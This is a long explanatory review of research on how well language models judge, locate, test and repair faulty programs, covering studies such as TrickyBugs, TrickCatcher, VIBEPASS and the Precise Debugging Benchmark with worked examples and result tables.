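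When a specification really is ambiguous, the most useful response would be to point that out and ask what the author meant, but a checker that can answer only yes or no has to guess.

### A newer judge that accepted wrong specifications

Not every checker leans towards rejection. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) studied *formal specifications*, which state what a program must do as precise logical conditions. Software called a verifier can prove that a program meets these conditions, but the proof is of little use if the conditions are wrong. The models in this experiment judged specifications for the verifier Verus, not Python programs.

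The researchers had models translate the English descriptions of 581 programming-contest problems into formal specifications. One of their simpler examples asks for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. A faulty translation requires only that the number be at the returned position. For the number 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], counting from 0, it accepts position 3 as well as the correct answer, 1.

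Agarwal and colleagues tested the specifications on official contest data and on inputs that competitors had written to break each other's programs. They then asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge the specifications it had written. It detected 74% of the 191 wrong specifications and accepted the other 49.

The closed models in Jin and Chen's 2026 paper accepted fewer of the faulty HumanEval and MBPP programs, at most 11% with any prompt. The 74% is only a detection rate, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-5.3-Codex would reject a correct specification. The model also judged its own work, which may have made it more lenient.

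The type of error may matter too. About 109 of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted every valid input and correct output in the tests, but failed because they also accepted something they should have rejected. In the sorted-list example, every condition in the faulty translation is true of the correct answer, but the translation omits "leftmost". To find this error, a checker has to detect that a condition is missing.

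## Faults inserted into existing programs: does the size of the edit matter?

A short search found no study that measures a checker's detection rate at different edit distances. The closest evidence comes from two experiments in which researchers put small faults into existing programs and asked models to locate or repair them. Neither gives much reason to think that the smallest edits, such as one-character changes, are the hardest to find.

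### Small edits and rare failures

The size of an edit does not reliably predict how often the program fails, as the counting function showed. In *A Semantic Model of Program Faults*, Offutt and Hayes (1995) measure the two separately. A fault's *syntactic size* is the smallest number of statements or tokens (names, numbers and operators) that someone has to change to get a correct program. Its *semantic size* is the share of valid inputs that are revealing inputs, meaning that the program gives a wrong result on them.

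The two sizes can combine in any way. The edits in the first, second and fourth rows of this table change the counting function, tested on random five-element lists of numbers between 1 and 100. The edit in the third row changes a leap-year rule.

| Change | Edit distance | Inputs that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| `x >= k` becomes `x > k` | 1 | 4.9% |
| `total += 1` becomes `total -= 1` | 1 | 84% |
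| `y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)` becomes `y % 4 == 0` | 35 | 0.75% |
| `return total` becomes `return len(xs) - total` | 10 | 100% |

With `-=`, the function returns the negative of the right answer, so it is correct only when the answer is 0. The shortened leap-year rule is wrong for only three years in every 400, such as 1700, 1800 and 1900, although it leaves out most of the original line.

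Offutt and Hayes's example of a large edit that rarely causes failures is computing the mean of a list instead of the median. They point out that the two are equal for many lists. But for three whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100, they are equal only about 1.5% of the time, so the program fails on nearly every test. Semantic size therefore depends on which inputs are counted and how often each occurs. Offutt and Hayes say that ideally it would reflect how people use the program.

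They also ran 500 random tests on every mutant that a mutation-testing tool produced for ten programs. Mutants from five of the tool's rules failed 31.6% of the tests on average, and the rest failed 39.9%. A mutant that fails 32% of random tests has only about a 2% chance of passing ten of them. Failure rates varied widely, but the averages suggest that a small mechanical edit won't usually produce a rare failure unless someone selects for one.

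Faults that look alike don't necessarily behave alike either. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, compared real faults in Java programs with artificial ones from four tools. They measured how similar the code looked and, separately, how similarly it behaved:

similarity of behaviour = tests that both fail / √(tests the first fails × tests the second fails).

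If a real fault fails two tests and an artificial one fails the same two plus a third, the similarity of their behaviour is 2/√6, or 0.82. Similarity of text did not predict similarity of behaviour. PiTest, a tool that makes simple mechanical edits, exactly reproduced the test failures of 65% of the real faults. DeepMutation, which learned from real bug fixes, did so for only 10%, although it also produced far fewer faults.

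### Why both one-character edits can look fine

*FLAG* (2023) describes a checker that tests whether a program looks like the code one would expect. A language model writes its own version of each line, and the checker compares it with the original, mainly by edit distance. The checker can also use the probability the model gave to each token.

Suppose this checker reads the counting function with `x > k`. If the model also writes `x > k`, the distance is 0 and the line looks fine. If the model writes `x >= k`, the distance is 1, the smallest possible difference. Harmless differences can easily be larger. If the model names a variable `count` where the program has `total`, the distance is 4, and a correct line looks more suspicious than the faulty one.

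The line with `-=` is also at distance 1 from the correct line, but it fails 17 times as often. How often a fault makes a program fail depends on what happens when the program runs, which a text comparison doesn't measure.

Token probabilities probably don't help much either. Both `>` and `>=` are common in comparisons, and only the words "at least" in the specification favour one of them. Subtracting from a variable called `total` is a little unusual, so a model might notice it, but the clue would be the variable's name. In Offutt and Hayes's version of this fault, a loop subtracts 1 from every element of an array `B` when it should add 1. `B[i]-1` looks as ordinary as `B[i]+1`, but the program fails on every input. This is all inferred from how such a checker works, since none of these studies tested it on the two edits.

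Tracing the list [4] with k = 4 through each faulty version proves that the version is wrong and shows which line is responsible. The answer should be 1. In the first version, `4 > 4` is false, so the total stays at 0. In the second, `4 >= 4` is true and the total goes from 0 to −1.

The checker still has to choose an input that reveals the bug. Any list with an element of at least k reveals the minus sign, but only a list that contains k reveals the wrong comparison. We therefore expect bugs that rarely cause failures to be harder to find mainly for a checker that tries arbitrary examples. The checker also has to trace the code correctly, which the models in the counterfeit study often failed to do even on inputs that reveal the bug.

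### Asking models for the faulty line

Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, took 637 Python and 670 Java programs, each at least 50 lines long and with a description of what it should do. They inserted four kinds of fault, each confined to one line:

- a loop that runs once too often or stops one step early
- an extra `return` that ends a function too soon
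- a swapped Boolean operator, such as "or" in place of "and"
- a swapped arithmetic operator, such as minus in place of plus

The prompt stated that the program gave incorrect output and asked for the line responsible. Because every program was faulty, the experiment has no false-alarm rate. Its success rates aren't detection rates either, because a model could locate a fault here that it would have missed if asked whether the program was correct.

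The table gives the share of faults that each model located, with Python first and Java second:

| Model | Off by one | Misplaced return | Boolean operator | Arithmetic operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% / 83% | 59% / 42% | 32% / 71% | 33% / 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33% / 71% | 45% / 11% | 36% / 52% | 37% / 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31% / 33% | 30% / 40% | 33% / 25% | 37% / 29% |
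| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% / 17% | 35% / 31% | 28% / 17% | 35% / 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30% / 38% | 40% / 36% | 25% / 14% | 29% / 15% |
| GPT-4o | 33% / 17% | 23% / 23% | 20% / 17% | 28% / 28% |
| Phi-4 14B | 19% / 8% | 24% / 16% | 20% / 11% | 22% / 13% |
| QwQ 32B | 17% / 4% | 14% / 16% | 15% / 11% | 14% / 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 18% / 4% | 11% / 9% | 13% / 10% | 12% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% / 8% | 9% / 7% | 12% / 6% | 16% / 11% |

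In Python, no model located more than 59% of any kind of fault, and most located fewer than a third. The Java results vary widely between models and kinds of fault. Claude 3.7 Sonnet located 69% of the swapped arithmetic operators and 11% of the misplaced returns, while its successor located 32% of the operators and 42% of the returns. The unrounded Java figures for off-by-one faults are all multiples of 1/24, so they probably come from only 24 programs.

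Even these rates overstate how often the models located the inserted faults, because Haroon and colleagues kept a fault only if at least one model had located it. They reasoned that the description might otherwise be too vague to identify the fault, but this rule also removed any fault that was too hard for all ten models.

Some of the edits may not have been bugs. The researchers don't describe running the programs to confirm that each edit changed the output. If a model names the edited line, that is some evidence of a real fault, but a failing test would be stronger evidence.

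### The same fault after a harmless change

When a model located a fault, Haroon and colleagues changed the program without altering its behaviour and tested the model on the same fault again. They renamed variables, added misleading comments, inserted code that never runs (*dead code*) or, in Java, rearranged the functions. The models then missed 78% of the faults they had previously located.

One of the programs places n queens on an n × n chessboard so that no two attack each other. It fills one column at a time and checks each new queen's row and two diagonals to the left. The faulty check of the downward diagonal uses `range(row, n-1, 1)` where `n-1` should be `n`, so it skips the bottom row. A 2 × 2 board, which has no solution, is enough to reveal the fault. The program places a queen in the bottom left corner, misses it when checking the top right corner, and returns an arrangement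 with queens in both.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified the faulty line. The researchers then renamed the main function `howManyQueens`, renamed the board `final_result` and added a comment describing the safety check as a count of the queens. After these changes, Claude incorrectly identified a line that stores finished arrangements as the faulty one.

Renaming variables reduced detection the least, with models again locating 29% of the faults they had found before, compared with 26% after misleading comments and 20% after dead code. In one program with dead code, the fault was in a line that moves a simulated car, but the model instead identified a logging call inside the block that never runs.

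Earlier experiments measured how comments and names shift a checker's verdict, largely by making it more or less likely to reject code. That effect can't explain the losses here, because the prompt already stated that the program was faulty. The changes affected where in the program the model looked for the fault.

Part of the 78% may still be ordinary variation between attempts. Haroon and colleagues selected faults that a model had located once, and they don't report how often it would locate them again in the unchanged program. Their results from adding more changes of the same kind are more convincing. The average success rate fell from 43% with one change to 29% with eight in Python, and from 16% to 9% in Java. The model had already located the faults used in both the one-change and eight-change tests, so the selection can't account for the decline.

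### Faults near the end of the program

Of the faults that models located, 56% were in the first quarter of the program's lines and 6% were in the last. Haroon and colleagues inserted faults in all four quarters. If each quarter received about the same number, models were roughly nine times as likely to locate a fault in the first quarter as in the last. The researchers suggest that models lose context or attend less to the code as a program goes on.

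Miscounted lines may be a simpler explanation for part of this. The programs averaged 250 lines, and an answer was correct only if it matched the recorded line number. Haroon and colleagues don't mention numbering the lines or accepting near misses. If the models had to count, they could have recognised the faulty statement but given the wrong number, more often further down the program. Inserted comments and dead code would also make counting harder. But renaming variables doesn't move any lines, and after that change models still missed 71% of the faults they had previously found.

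The newest model in the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. The average gain between successive versions of Claude and Gemini was only 1 to 2 percentage points, but nobody has published results on these programs for the stronger models of 2026.

### Repairing a fault without locating it

A repair might look like better evidence than a line number, since the model has to produce a program that works. But suppose a model receives the counting function with `x > k` and returns this:

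```python
def count_at_least(xs, k):
    return sum(1 for x in xs if x >= k)
```

The new function passes every test. The model could have written it from the specification alone, so the tests don't show whether it noticed the wrong comparison in the faulty program.

In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2026) aimed to distinguish targeted repairs from rewrites. They had GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert one-line bugs into correct Python solutions and kept only the bugs that made a solution fail its tests. They then combined up to four bugs in a program, at least three lines apart. They removed the programs that at least seven of nine models repaired perfectly, which left 5,751.

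The instructions told the models to change as little as possible. Zhu and colleagues scored each repair in three ways:

- The *pass rate* is the share of repaired programs that pass all the tests.
- *Recall* is the share of bugs that the model fixed. For each bug, the scorer corrects all the others, puts in only the model's edit for this one and runs the tests.
- *Precision* is the share of the model's changed lines that the repair needed. The scorer allows up to two extra lines per bug if the model's fix depends on them.

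The precision and recall of an edit differ from those of a checker's verdicts. If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes them by changing only those two lines, its edit precision is 100%. If it changes ten lines when two would have been enough, its edit precision is 20%, even though the program works equally well.

For the multi-line version, the researchers inserted bugs spanning two to four neighbouring lines. They discarded a bug if correcting only some of its lines made the program pass the tests. This set has 256 programs, and the researchers evaluated only the three models that had made the bugs.

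| Model | One-line bugs: precision, recall, pass rate | Multi-line bugs: precision, recall, pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72%, 81%, 76% | 66%, 74%, 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71%, 84%, 78% | 58%, 73%, 73% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 66%, 77%, 70% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45%, 71%, 79% | not tested |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 40%, 72%, 76% | 28%, 59%, 77% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had the highest pass rate of the nine models on one-line bugs, but fewer than half of the lines it changed were needed for the repair. GPT-5.1-Codex had the highest pass rate on multi-line bugs and by far the lowest precision. A benchmark that used only tests would rank both above Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made much more targeted repairs.

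GPT-5.1-Codex's recall on multi-line bugs is 59%, but 77% of its repaired programs passed all the tests, so it should have fixed at least 77% of the bugs. Recall is lower because when a model restructures a program, its lines may no longer fit into the original, and the scorer then can't count the fix. Zhu and colleagues inspected 240 repairs by hand and found that recall was below 100% in 16.5% of the passing ones, mostly because of rewriting. The score therefore understates how many bugs the models removed.

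Low precision doesn't prove that a model failed to locate the fault. A model can find the faulty comparison, then rewrite the whole loop in a different style. Among passing repairs with imperfect precision, only 7.8% of the edits regenerated the whole solution, while 66.8% changed parts that were already correct.

Precision depended heavily on the instructions. When Zhu and colleagues let the models debug freely, Gemini's precision fell by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell to below 20%. Letting models revise their repairs, with or without test results, raised the pass rate but not the precision. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached only about 50% precision when it could run the tests.

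*Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) proposes that if a programmer submitted a faulty solution and later corrected it, the size of that correction can serve as a threshold. A model that changes much more than that has probably written a new solution.

Whether this matters depends on what the repair is for. A rewrite that passes tests the original fails still proves that the original was wrong, so it can support a checker's verdict. But it doesn't show a reviewer where the fault was, and it gives them more new code to read. Rewriting can also introduce new bugs, and 39% of the failed repairs that were partly correct fixed every original bug but broke something else.

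### Is a larger edit easier to find?

Haroon and colleagues' four kinds of fault differ in size, which allows a rough comparison. Swapping an arithmetic operator usually changes one character, moving a loop bound by one usually adds two, turning `and` into `or` has an edit distance of three, and a misplaced `return` adds a whole statement. In Python, the ten models located an average of 26% of the operator swaps, 27% of the shifted loop bounds, 23% of the `and`-to-`or` changes and 29% of the misplaced returns. The largest edit was slightly easier to locate than the others, but the rates don't rise steadily with size. The kinds of fault also differ in where they can occur and how often they make a program fail, and the researchers didn't measure these differences.

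The models that Zhu and colleagues tested did worse on larger bugs. Before the researchers removed the easy programs, recall on one-line bugs was 86% for Claude, 88% for Gemini and 78% for GPT-5.1-Codex, and it was 12 to 18 percentage points lower on multi-line bugs. This isn't a clean comparison because the programs with multi-line bugs were longer, and repairing several lines takes more than noticing that they are wrong. Still, the results don't support the idea that larger edits are easier to detect.

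Bugs of the same size can also differ a lot in difficulty. Every bug in the main set changed one line, but the models fixed 83% of the bugs that GPT-5.1-Codex made and 68% of those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made.

A direct test would give one checker programs with faults at different edit distances, say 1, 5, 20 and 50, but with the same failure rate and similar positions in the program. It would then vary the failure rate while keeping the edit distance fixed. The test set would also need correct programs to measure false alarms.

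The range of distances should probably go higher still. In *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024), the median distance between a model's faulty programs and correct code was around or above 100 edits for each of six models, and 84% of the faulty programs were more than 50 edits away. Some of that distance may come from a different but valid approach to the problem, so the smallest possible fix could be much shorter. Even so, a checker that reads model-written code will encounter many faults that are more than a one-character slip such as a missing equals sign.

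## Programs that pass the available tests: TrickyBugs and VIBEPASS

Programs that have already passed a set of tests are a natural place to look for bugs that rarely cause failures. Liu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Who Judges the Judge*, took 541,552 programs that the contest website AtCoder had accepted and ran them on new inputs. They found 3,440 bugs, and 43.4% of the 939 problems had at least one wrong program among the accepted ones. (Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, cite the same study but give 43.1%.)

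That percentage is a share of problems, not programs. If each bug belongs to a different program, about 0.6% of the accepted programs (one in 157) were wrong. There were 577 accepted programs per problem on average, so if the wrong ones had been spread evenly, more than 97% of the problems would have had at least one. The wrong programs must therefore be concentrated in certain problems, presumably those with weaker tests or a special case that is easy to overlook.

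### How the researchers found the wrong programs

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *TrickyBugs*, describe the method and publish a cleaned-up collection of the programs. For each problem, they did the following:

1. They wrote a script that draws random valid inputs, and generated 100 of them.
2. They ran every accepted program on each input.
3. They took the most common output as the right answer and classed any program that gave a different output as faulty.

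They left out 48 problems that allow more than one correct output for the same input.

Trusting the most common output is reasonable here because many people wrote the programs independently. If 99 programs print "yes" and one prints "no", the one that prints "no" is almost certainly wrong. The method would fail if most people had made the same mistake, so the researchers manually checked the cases where 95% or fewer of the programs agreed.

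The cleaned-up collection has 3,043 faulty programs from 324 problems. The 846 Python programs average 14 lines each. AtCoder had tested the programs on an average of 28 inputs per problem.

Even the original count is probably too low. A program that fails on one valid input in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of failing at least one of 100 random tests. Liu and colleagues consider 100 inputs enough because the number of faulty programs levelled off around the 95th input, but five more inputs are too few to establish that it had stopped rising.

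### What full coverage misses

AtCoder's tests look strong by the usual measures. They executed every line in 88.2% of the wrong programs and every branch in 78.9%. In 32.5%, they also killed every mutant of the program, which is a perfect mutation score.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, give an example that shows how this can happen. The specification gives three whole numbers from 1 to 10 and asks whether they are 5, 7 and 5 in some order. Written as working Python, the faulty program is:

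```python
numbers = list(map(int, input().split()))
print("YES" if sum(numbers) == 17 else "NO")
```

It passes these four tests:

| Input | Right answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 7 7 | NO | 19 |
| 5 5 7 | YES | 17 |
| 5 6 7 | NO | 18 |
| 7 5 5 | YES | 17 |

The tests execute both lines and produce both answers, so line and branch coverage are complete. But 5, 4 and 8 also add up to 17, so the program wrongly prints YES for them. Of the 1,000 possible inputs, 75 have a sum of 17. Three of those are arrangements of 5, 5 and 7, and the other 72 reveal the bug.

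Mutation testing finds a gap in these tests, but filling it doesn't expose the bug. Changing `==` to `<=` produces a mutant that passes all four tests, because none of them has a sum below 17. Adding the input 1 1 1, with the answer NO, kills it. The five tests also kill the mutants that replace 17 with 16 or 18, change `==` to `>=`, or swap the two answers. The faulty program still passes all five. Killing these mutants shows that the tests would catch small changes to the program, but not that they would catch its actual mistake, which is using the sum at all.

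These percentages don't show that coverage is useless. Contest programs are short, so 28 tests will often execute every line whether or not the program is correct, and the figures describe only the wrong programs that passed the tests. But a study of large Java programs also gives evidence against relying on coverage. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021) presents the study and states its conclusion in the title.

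### When the answer key is wrong

Weak tests also distort a checker's score, because rightly rejecting a program with a hidden bug counts as a false alarm. Suppose a share m of the programs labelled correct are really faulty. The published false-alarm rate will then be

(1 − m) × F + m × D,

where F is the checker's false-alarm rate on programs that really are correct, and D is its detection rate on the hidden bugs.

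Suppose m is 5%, meaning that 5% of the programs labeled correct have hidden bugs, and two checkers each reject 3% of the truly correct programs. The first detects 95% of the hidden bugs and gets a published false-alarm rate of 7.6%. The second detects only 40% of them and gets about 4.9%, so it looks better than the first. A perfect checker would get a published rate of 5%, even though it never rejects a truly correct program.

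For contest programs that people wrote, the effect is probably small. The 846 faulty Python programs in TrickyBugs came from about 169,000 accepted ones, so m is at least 0.5%. Python650 took its correct programs from CodeNet, which Hort and Moonen trace to AtCoder and a similar site, Aizu. At the same rate, one or two of the 316 programs labeled correct would be faulty, unless the annotators caught them. One or two of o3-mini's 11 false alarms might therefore be real detections, but this would barely change Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count of 125.

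Model-written programs checked by only a few tests are a bigger worry. For 151 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, Liu and colleagues found a model-written program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones in EvalPlus. They searched existing collections of model-written programs for such cases, so the result doesn't give a value for m. But it means that the original tests for nearly every task accept some plausible wrong program.

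### TrickCatcher: comparing a program with its variants

To expose a hidden bug, a tester needs an input that reveals it and some way of knowing the right output. AtCoder's accepted programs supplied the right outputs for TrickyBugs, but a programmer usually has only one program. Liu and colleagues built a method called TrickCatcher, in which a language model writes the others. It has three steps:

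1. The model receives the specification and the program, looks for a bug and returns a complete repaired program. The researchers sampled ten of these variants. TrickCatcher throws away any variant that fails the existing tests.
2. The model writes a Python script that generates valid inputs. When the researchers asked for the inputs directly, 40% of them broke the specification's rules.
3. TrickCatcher runs the original program and the variants on each input. If any variant disagrees with the original, it takes the most common output among the variants that disagree as the right answer. It then reports a test that the original fails.

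The last step ignores the variants that agree with the original, however many there are. People who write programs separately don't often make the same mistake, but a variant that starts from a faulty program can easily keep its bug.

Suppose four variants of the sum program survive, and only one compares the sorted numbers with 5, 5 and 7. For the input 5 4 8, that variant prints NO, while the original program and the other three variants print YES. A majority vote would choose YES and miss the bug, but TrickCatcher correctly chooses NO.

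However, a single bad variant can cause a false alarm. One variant in the researchers' illustration prints YES if the sum is at most 17. It passes all four existing tests, so the filter would keep it. For the input 1 1 1, the original correctly prints NO and the bad variant prints YES. If no other variant disagrees with the original, TrickCatcher treats YES as the right answer. The same happens for the 500 of the 1,000 inputs whose sum is below 17.

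Liu and colleagues tested the method on 366 human-written programs from TrickyBugs and 151 model-written ones from EvalPlus. *Recall* here is the detection rate, and precision is the share of reported failures that are real. These results use ten variants:

| Faulty programs | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 for Differential Prompting | F1 for repair alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 human-written, C++ | 29% | 70% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
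| 115 human-written, Python | 29% | 78% | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 151 model-written, Python | 37% | 83% | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Differential Prompting is an earlier method that writes variants from the specification alone and takes a majority vote. The table gives its best result on each set. "Repair alone" means asking the model to fix the program, as in TrickCatcher's first step.

TrickCatcher had the highest F1 on every set but still missed most of the bugs. Its lead on model-written programs is smaller than in the headline comparison, which is with Differential Prompting. Liu and colleagues call that method the best rival, but repair alone did better on these programs. Repair alone had a recall of 41%, higher than TrickCatcher's, but a precision of only 50%.

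Asking the model directly for a test that reveals the bug achieved a recall below 4% on all three sets. However, the model was a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, and TrickCatcher's results improve with a better model. With DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, TrickCatcher's recall on the model-written programs rose to 44% and its precision to 90%.

The researchers also tested changes to individual steps of the method on the C++ programs. With variants written from the specification, replacing the majority vote with TrickCatcher's rule raised recall from 16% to 22% and precision from 48% to 59%. In the full method, generating inputs with a script instead of asking the model for them directly raised precision from 47% to 70%.

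A variant with bugs of its own can still expose a bug in the program under test, because the two can fail on different inputs. On TrickyBugs, 23% of the variants that gave the right answer on a bug-revealing input were wrong on some other input.

When the researchers ran the methods on correct programs from EvalPlus, TrickCatcher produced an average of 2.6 to 5.0 false positives, depending on the number of variants. Differential Prompting produced 28 to 41, mostly because its inputs were invalid. None of TrickCatcher's came from an invalid input.

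### Adding a model's bug to a human one

*Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) extends TrickyBugs with bugs inserted by GPT-5 and a smaller open model from OpenAI. Each model added one bug to each of the 3,043 faulty programs and 1,361 repaired versions. With the original faulty programs, the total is 11,851.

Granger and colleagues used 135 difficult programs to test whether a model could identify who had made a bug, find the bug and repair it. Programs with both a human and a model bug were harder to repair, and the model didn't fix any of those written in C++. However, the trial was small, and two bugs are naturally harder to repair than one. They also don't report how often a checker can tell the faulty programs from correct ones.

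The researchers checked the inserted bugs only for valid syntax and compilation, so some may be harmless. Anyone measuring detection rates with this collection would first have to run the programs and confirm that each edit changes the output.

### An input that proves the bug

A revealing input can prove a checker right even when the answer key is wrong.

*CodeHacker*, a system in which a language model attacks contest programs, shows what such a proof requires. *CodeHacker* (2026) sets three conditions:

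- The input obeys the rules in the specification.
- A trusted solution handles it correctly.
- The program under attack fails on it.

The model supplies only the input, and the trusted solution supplies the correct output, so the model can't invalidate a good input by predicting the wrong output.

In the sum program, 0 8 9 also adds up to 17 and makes the program print YES. But the specification allows only numbers from 1 to 10, so this output isn't evidence of a bug. The trusted solution may also have a bug that its tests missed.

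A valid input that exposes a bug proves that a program is wrong, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the program is right. A checker that must support every rejection with such an input will raise few false alarms, but it will also pass some programs despite good reason to suspect a bug.

People also find such inputs hard to produce. On the contest website Codeforces, competitors can earn points by "hacking" a rival's program, or finding an input that makes it fail, and they lose points if the attempt is unsuccessful. Hort and Moonen counted about a million attempts, of which roughly 40% succeeded and 15% used an invalid input. Competitors chose which programs to attack, so the 40% isn't a detection rate for a fixed set of programs.

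### VIBEPASS: judge, test and repair

*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can, in sequence, judge a program, produce an input that reveals the bug, and repair it. The test set has 173 faulty Python programs for 76 problems, mostly hard ones, from LeetCode and AtCoder. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote the programs, and some of the same models later took the test. The researchers kept only programs that give wrong answers, not those that crash or run out of time.

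Each faulty program in VIBEPASS passes between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The median is 71%, but a quarter of the programs pass 43% or less. These bugs are therefore much easier to expose than those in TrickyBugs, where every program had passed all the official tests. A programmer with the official tests would reject every VIBEPASS program, so the set is closer to the situation of someone who has only a few tests, all of which the faulty program happens to pass.

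For each program, the researchers measured whether the model could produce:

- a valid input, which obeys the specification
- a revealing input, on which the faulty program and an accepted human solution give different outputs
- a complete test, which consists of a revealing input and the right output for it

They ran this test in two ways. In one, they told the model that the program was faulty. In the other, the model had to judge the program first and write a test only if it found the program faulty. The table gives the share of the 173 programs on which each model succeeded:

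| Model | Told: valid input | Told: revealing input | Told: complete test | Not told: judged faulty | Not told: judged faulty and complete test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 80% | 80% | 83% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% | 72% | 71% | 79% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76% | 67% | 65% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 68% | 84% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 90% | 73% | 72% | 85% | 64% |
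| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 72% | 69% | 83% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 64% | 63% | 75% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 70% | 69% | 80% | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | 89% | 63% | 61% | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-5 nano | 93% | 58% | 52% | 55% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90% | 32% | 26% | 40% | 16% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 67% | 47% | 39% | 57% | 13% |
| Average | 86% | 64% | 61% | 71% | 50% |

All 173 programs are faulty, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the share judged faulty. The last column is harder to inflate because the model must support its rejection with a working test.

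### Where the chain breaks

When the models knew that a program had a bug, the hardest step was finding an input that revealed it. On average, they produced valid inputs for 86% of the programs but inputs that revealed the bug for only 64%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had little trouble following the rules for inputs, but fewer than four in ten of its valid inputs revealed the bug. Nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's valid inputs did.

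Models had less trouble giving the right output than finding an input that revealed the bug. When they found such an input, they also gave the right output 96% of the time on average. Older models in the counterfeit study tended to give a correct program's output instead of the faulty program's. That mistake would help here, because the test requires the correct output.

The models did worse when they had to decide for themselves whether there was a bug. They judged 71% of the programs faulty, and the share with a complete test fell from 61% to 50%. In more than half of the failures, the model accepted the faulty program as correct.

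Wrong outputs also became more common, though this is hard to see in the overall averages. GPT-5 nano judged the program faulty and found a revealing input in 35% of cases, but also supplied the right output in only 18%. For Nemotron, the figures were 40% and 13%. The drop was much smaller for both models when they knew that the program was faulty. Supplying the right output after finding a revealing input was therefore not trivial for these models when they had to judge first, although Bansal and colleagues describe it that way.

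After being told that a program contained a bug, models produced a complete test in 34% of cases where they had accepted the program when judging for themselves, and in 71% of cases where they had correctly rejected it. So, once told, they could expose some of the bugs they had missed, but not most.

How well a model solved problems was a poor guide to how well it exposed wrong solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the problems, more than any other model, and wrote complete tests for 69% of the faulty programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only 58% but wrote complete tests for 71%. Six of the twelve models scored higher at exposing bugs than at solving problems. This is some evidence against a general rule that refuting a solution is harder than writing one, although the two scores weight the problems differently because some problems have several faulty programs.

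The programs used to judge the tests have weaknesses too. For each problem, GPT-5 mini wrote a program that checks whether inputs are valid. The researchers made sure it accepted every official input, but it could also accept an invalid input if it left out a rule. For the three-number problem, a checker without the lower limit of 1 would let 0 8 9 count as a valid revealing input. The human solutions had also passed only the official tests, so Bansal and colleagues call them "silver" solutions.

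### Does a test help with the repair?

In the repair task, the model always knew that the program was faulty, and its repair had to pass all the official tests. It worked under one of three conditions. It received no test, it wrote its own test first, or it received a test from the earlier task. The tests in the last two conditions could be wrong. These are the shares of successful repairs:

| Model | No test | Own test | Supplied test |
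|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 56.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 63.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.0% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 48.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.5% | 34.5% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.0% | 37.5% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29.0% | 15.5% | 29.5% |
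| GPT-5 nano | 24.0% | 23.5% | 28.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 16.0% | 9.5% | 9.0% |
| Average | 47.6% | 41.6% | 45.9% |

Writing a test first helped only GPT-5 mini. The other ten models repaired fewer programs than they did without a test, and Gemini 3 Flash's repair rate fell by more than 14 percentage points. A likely reason is that only 55% of the models' own tests were complete. A test with the wrong expected output can lead a model to change correct code.

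Good tests didn't help much either. Bansal and colleagues looked separately at the programs for which both the model's own test and the supplied one were valid and revealed the bug. The models repaired 63.9% of these with no test, 64.2% with their own and 57.8% with the supplied one. Having their own test made almost no difference, but the researchers emphasise that the models did better with it than with the supplied one, and suggest that it fits better with the model's diagnosis of the bug.

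One possible explanation is that a model that can write a revealing test has usually found the bug already, so the test gives it little new information. That would also explain why models repaired these programs more often than the rest. The comparison leaves out the bugs that a model can't find, so it doesn't show how much a correct test would help with them, although those are the bugs for which a programmer would most want to supply one.

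Small differences in the repair table don't mean much because the researchers ran each experiment only once. The success rates for individual models are all multiples of half a percentage point, which fits a set of 200 programs better than one of 173, so the repair task may have used a different version of the set.

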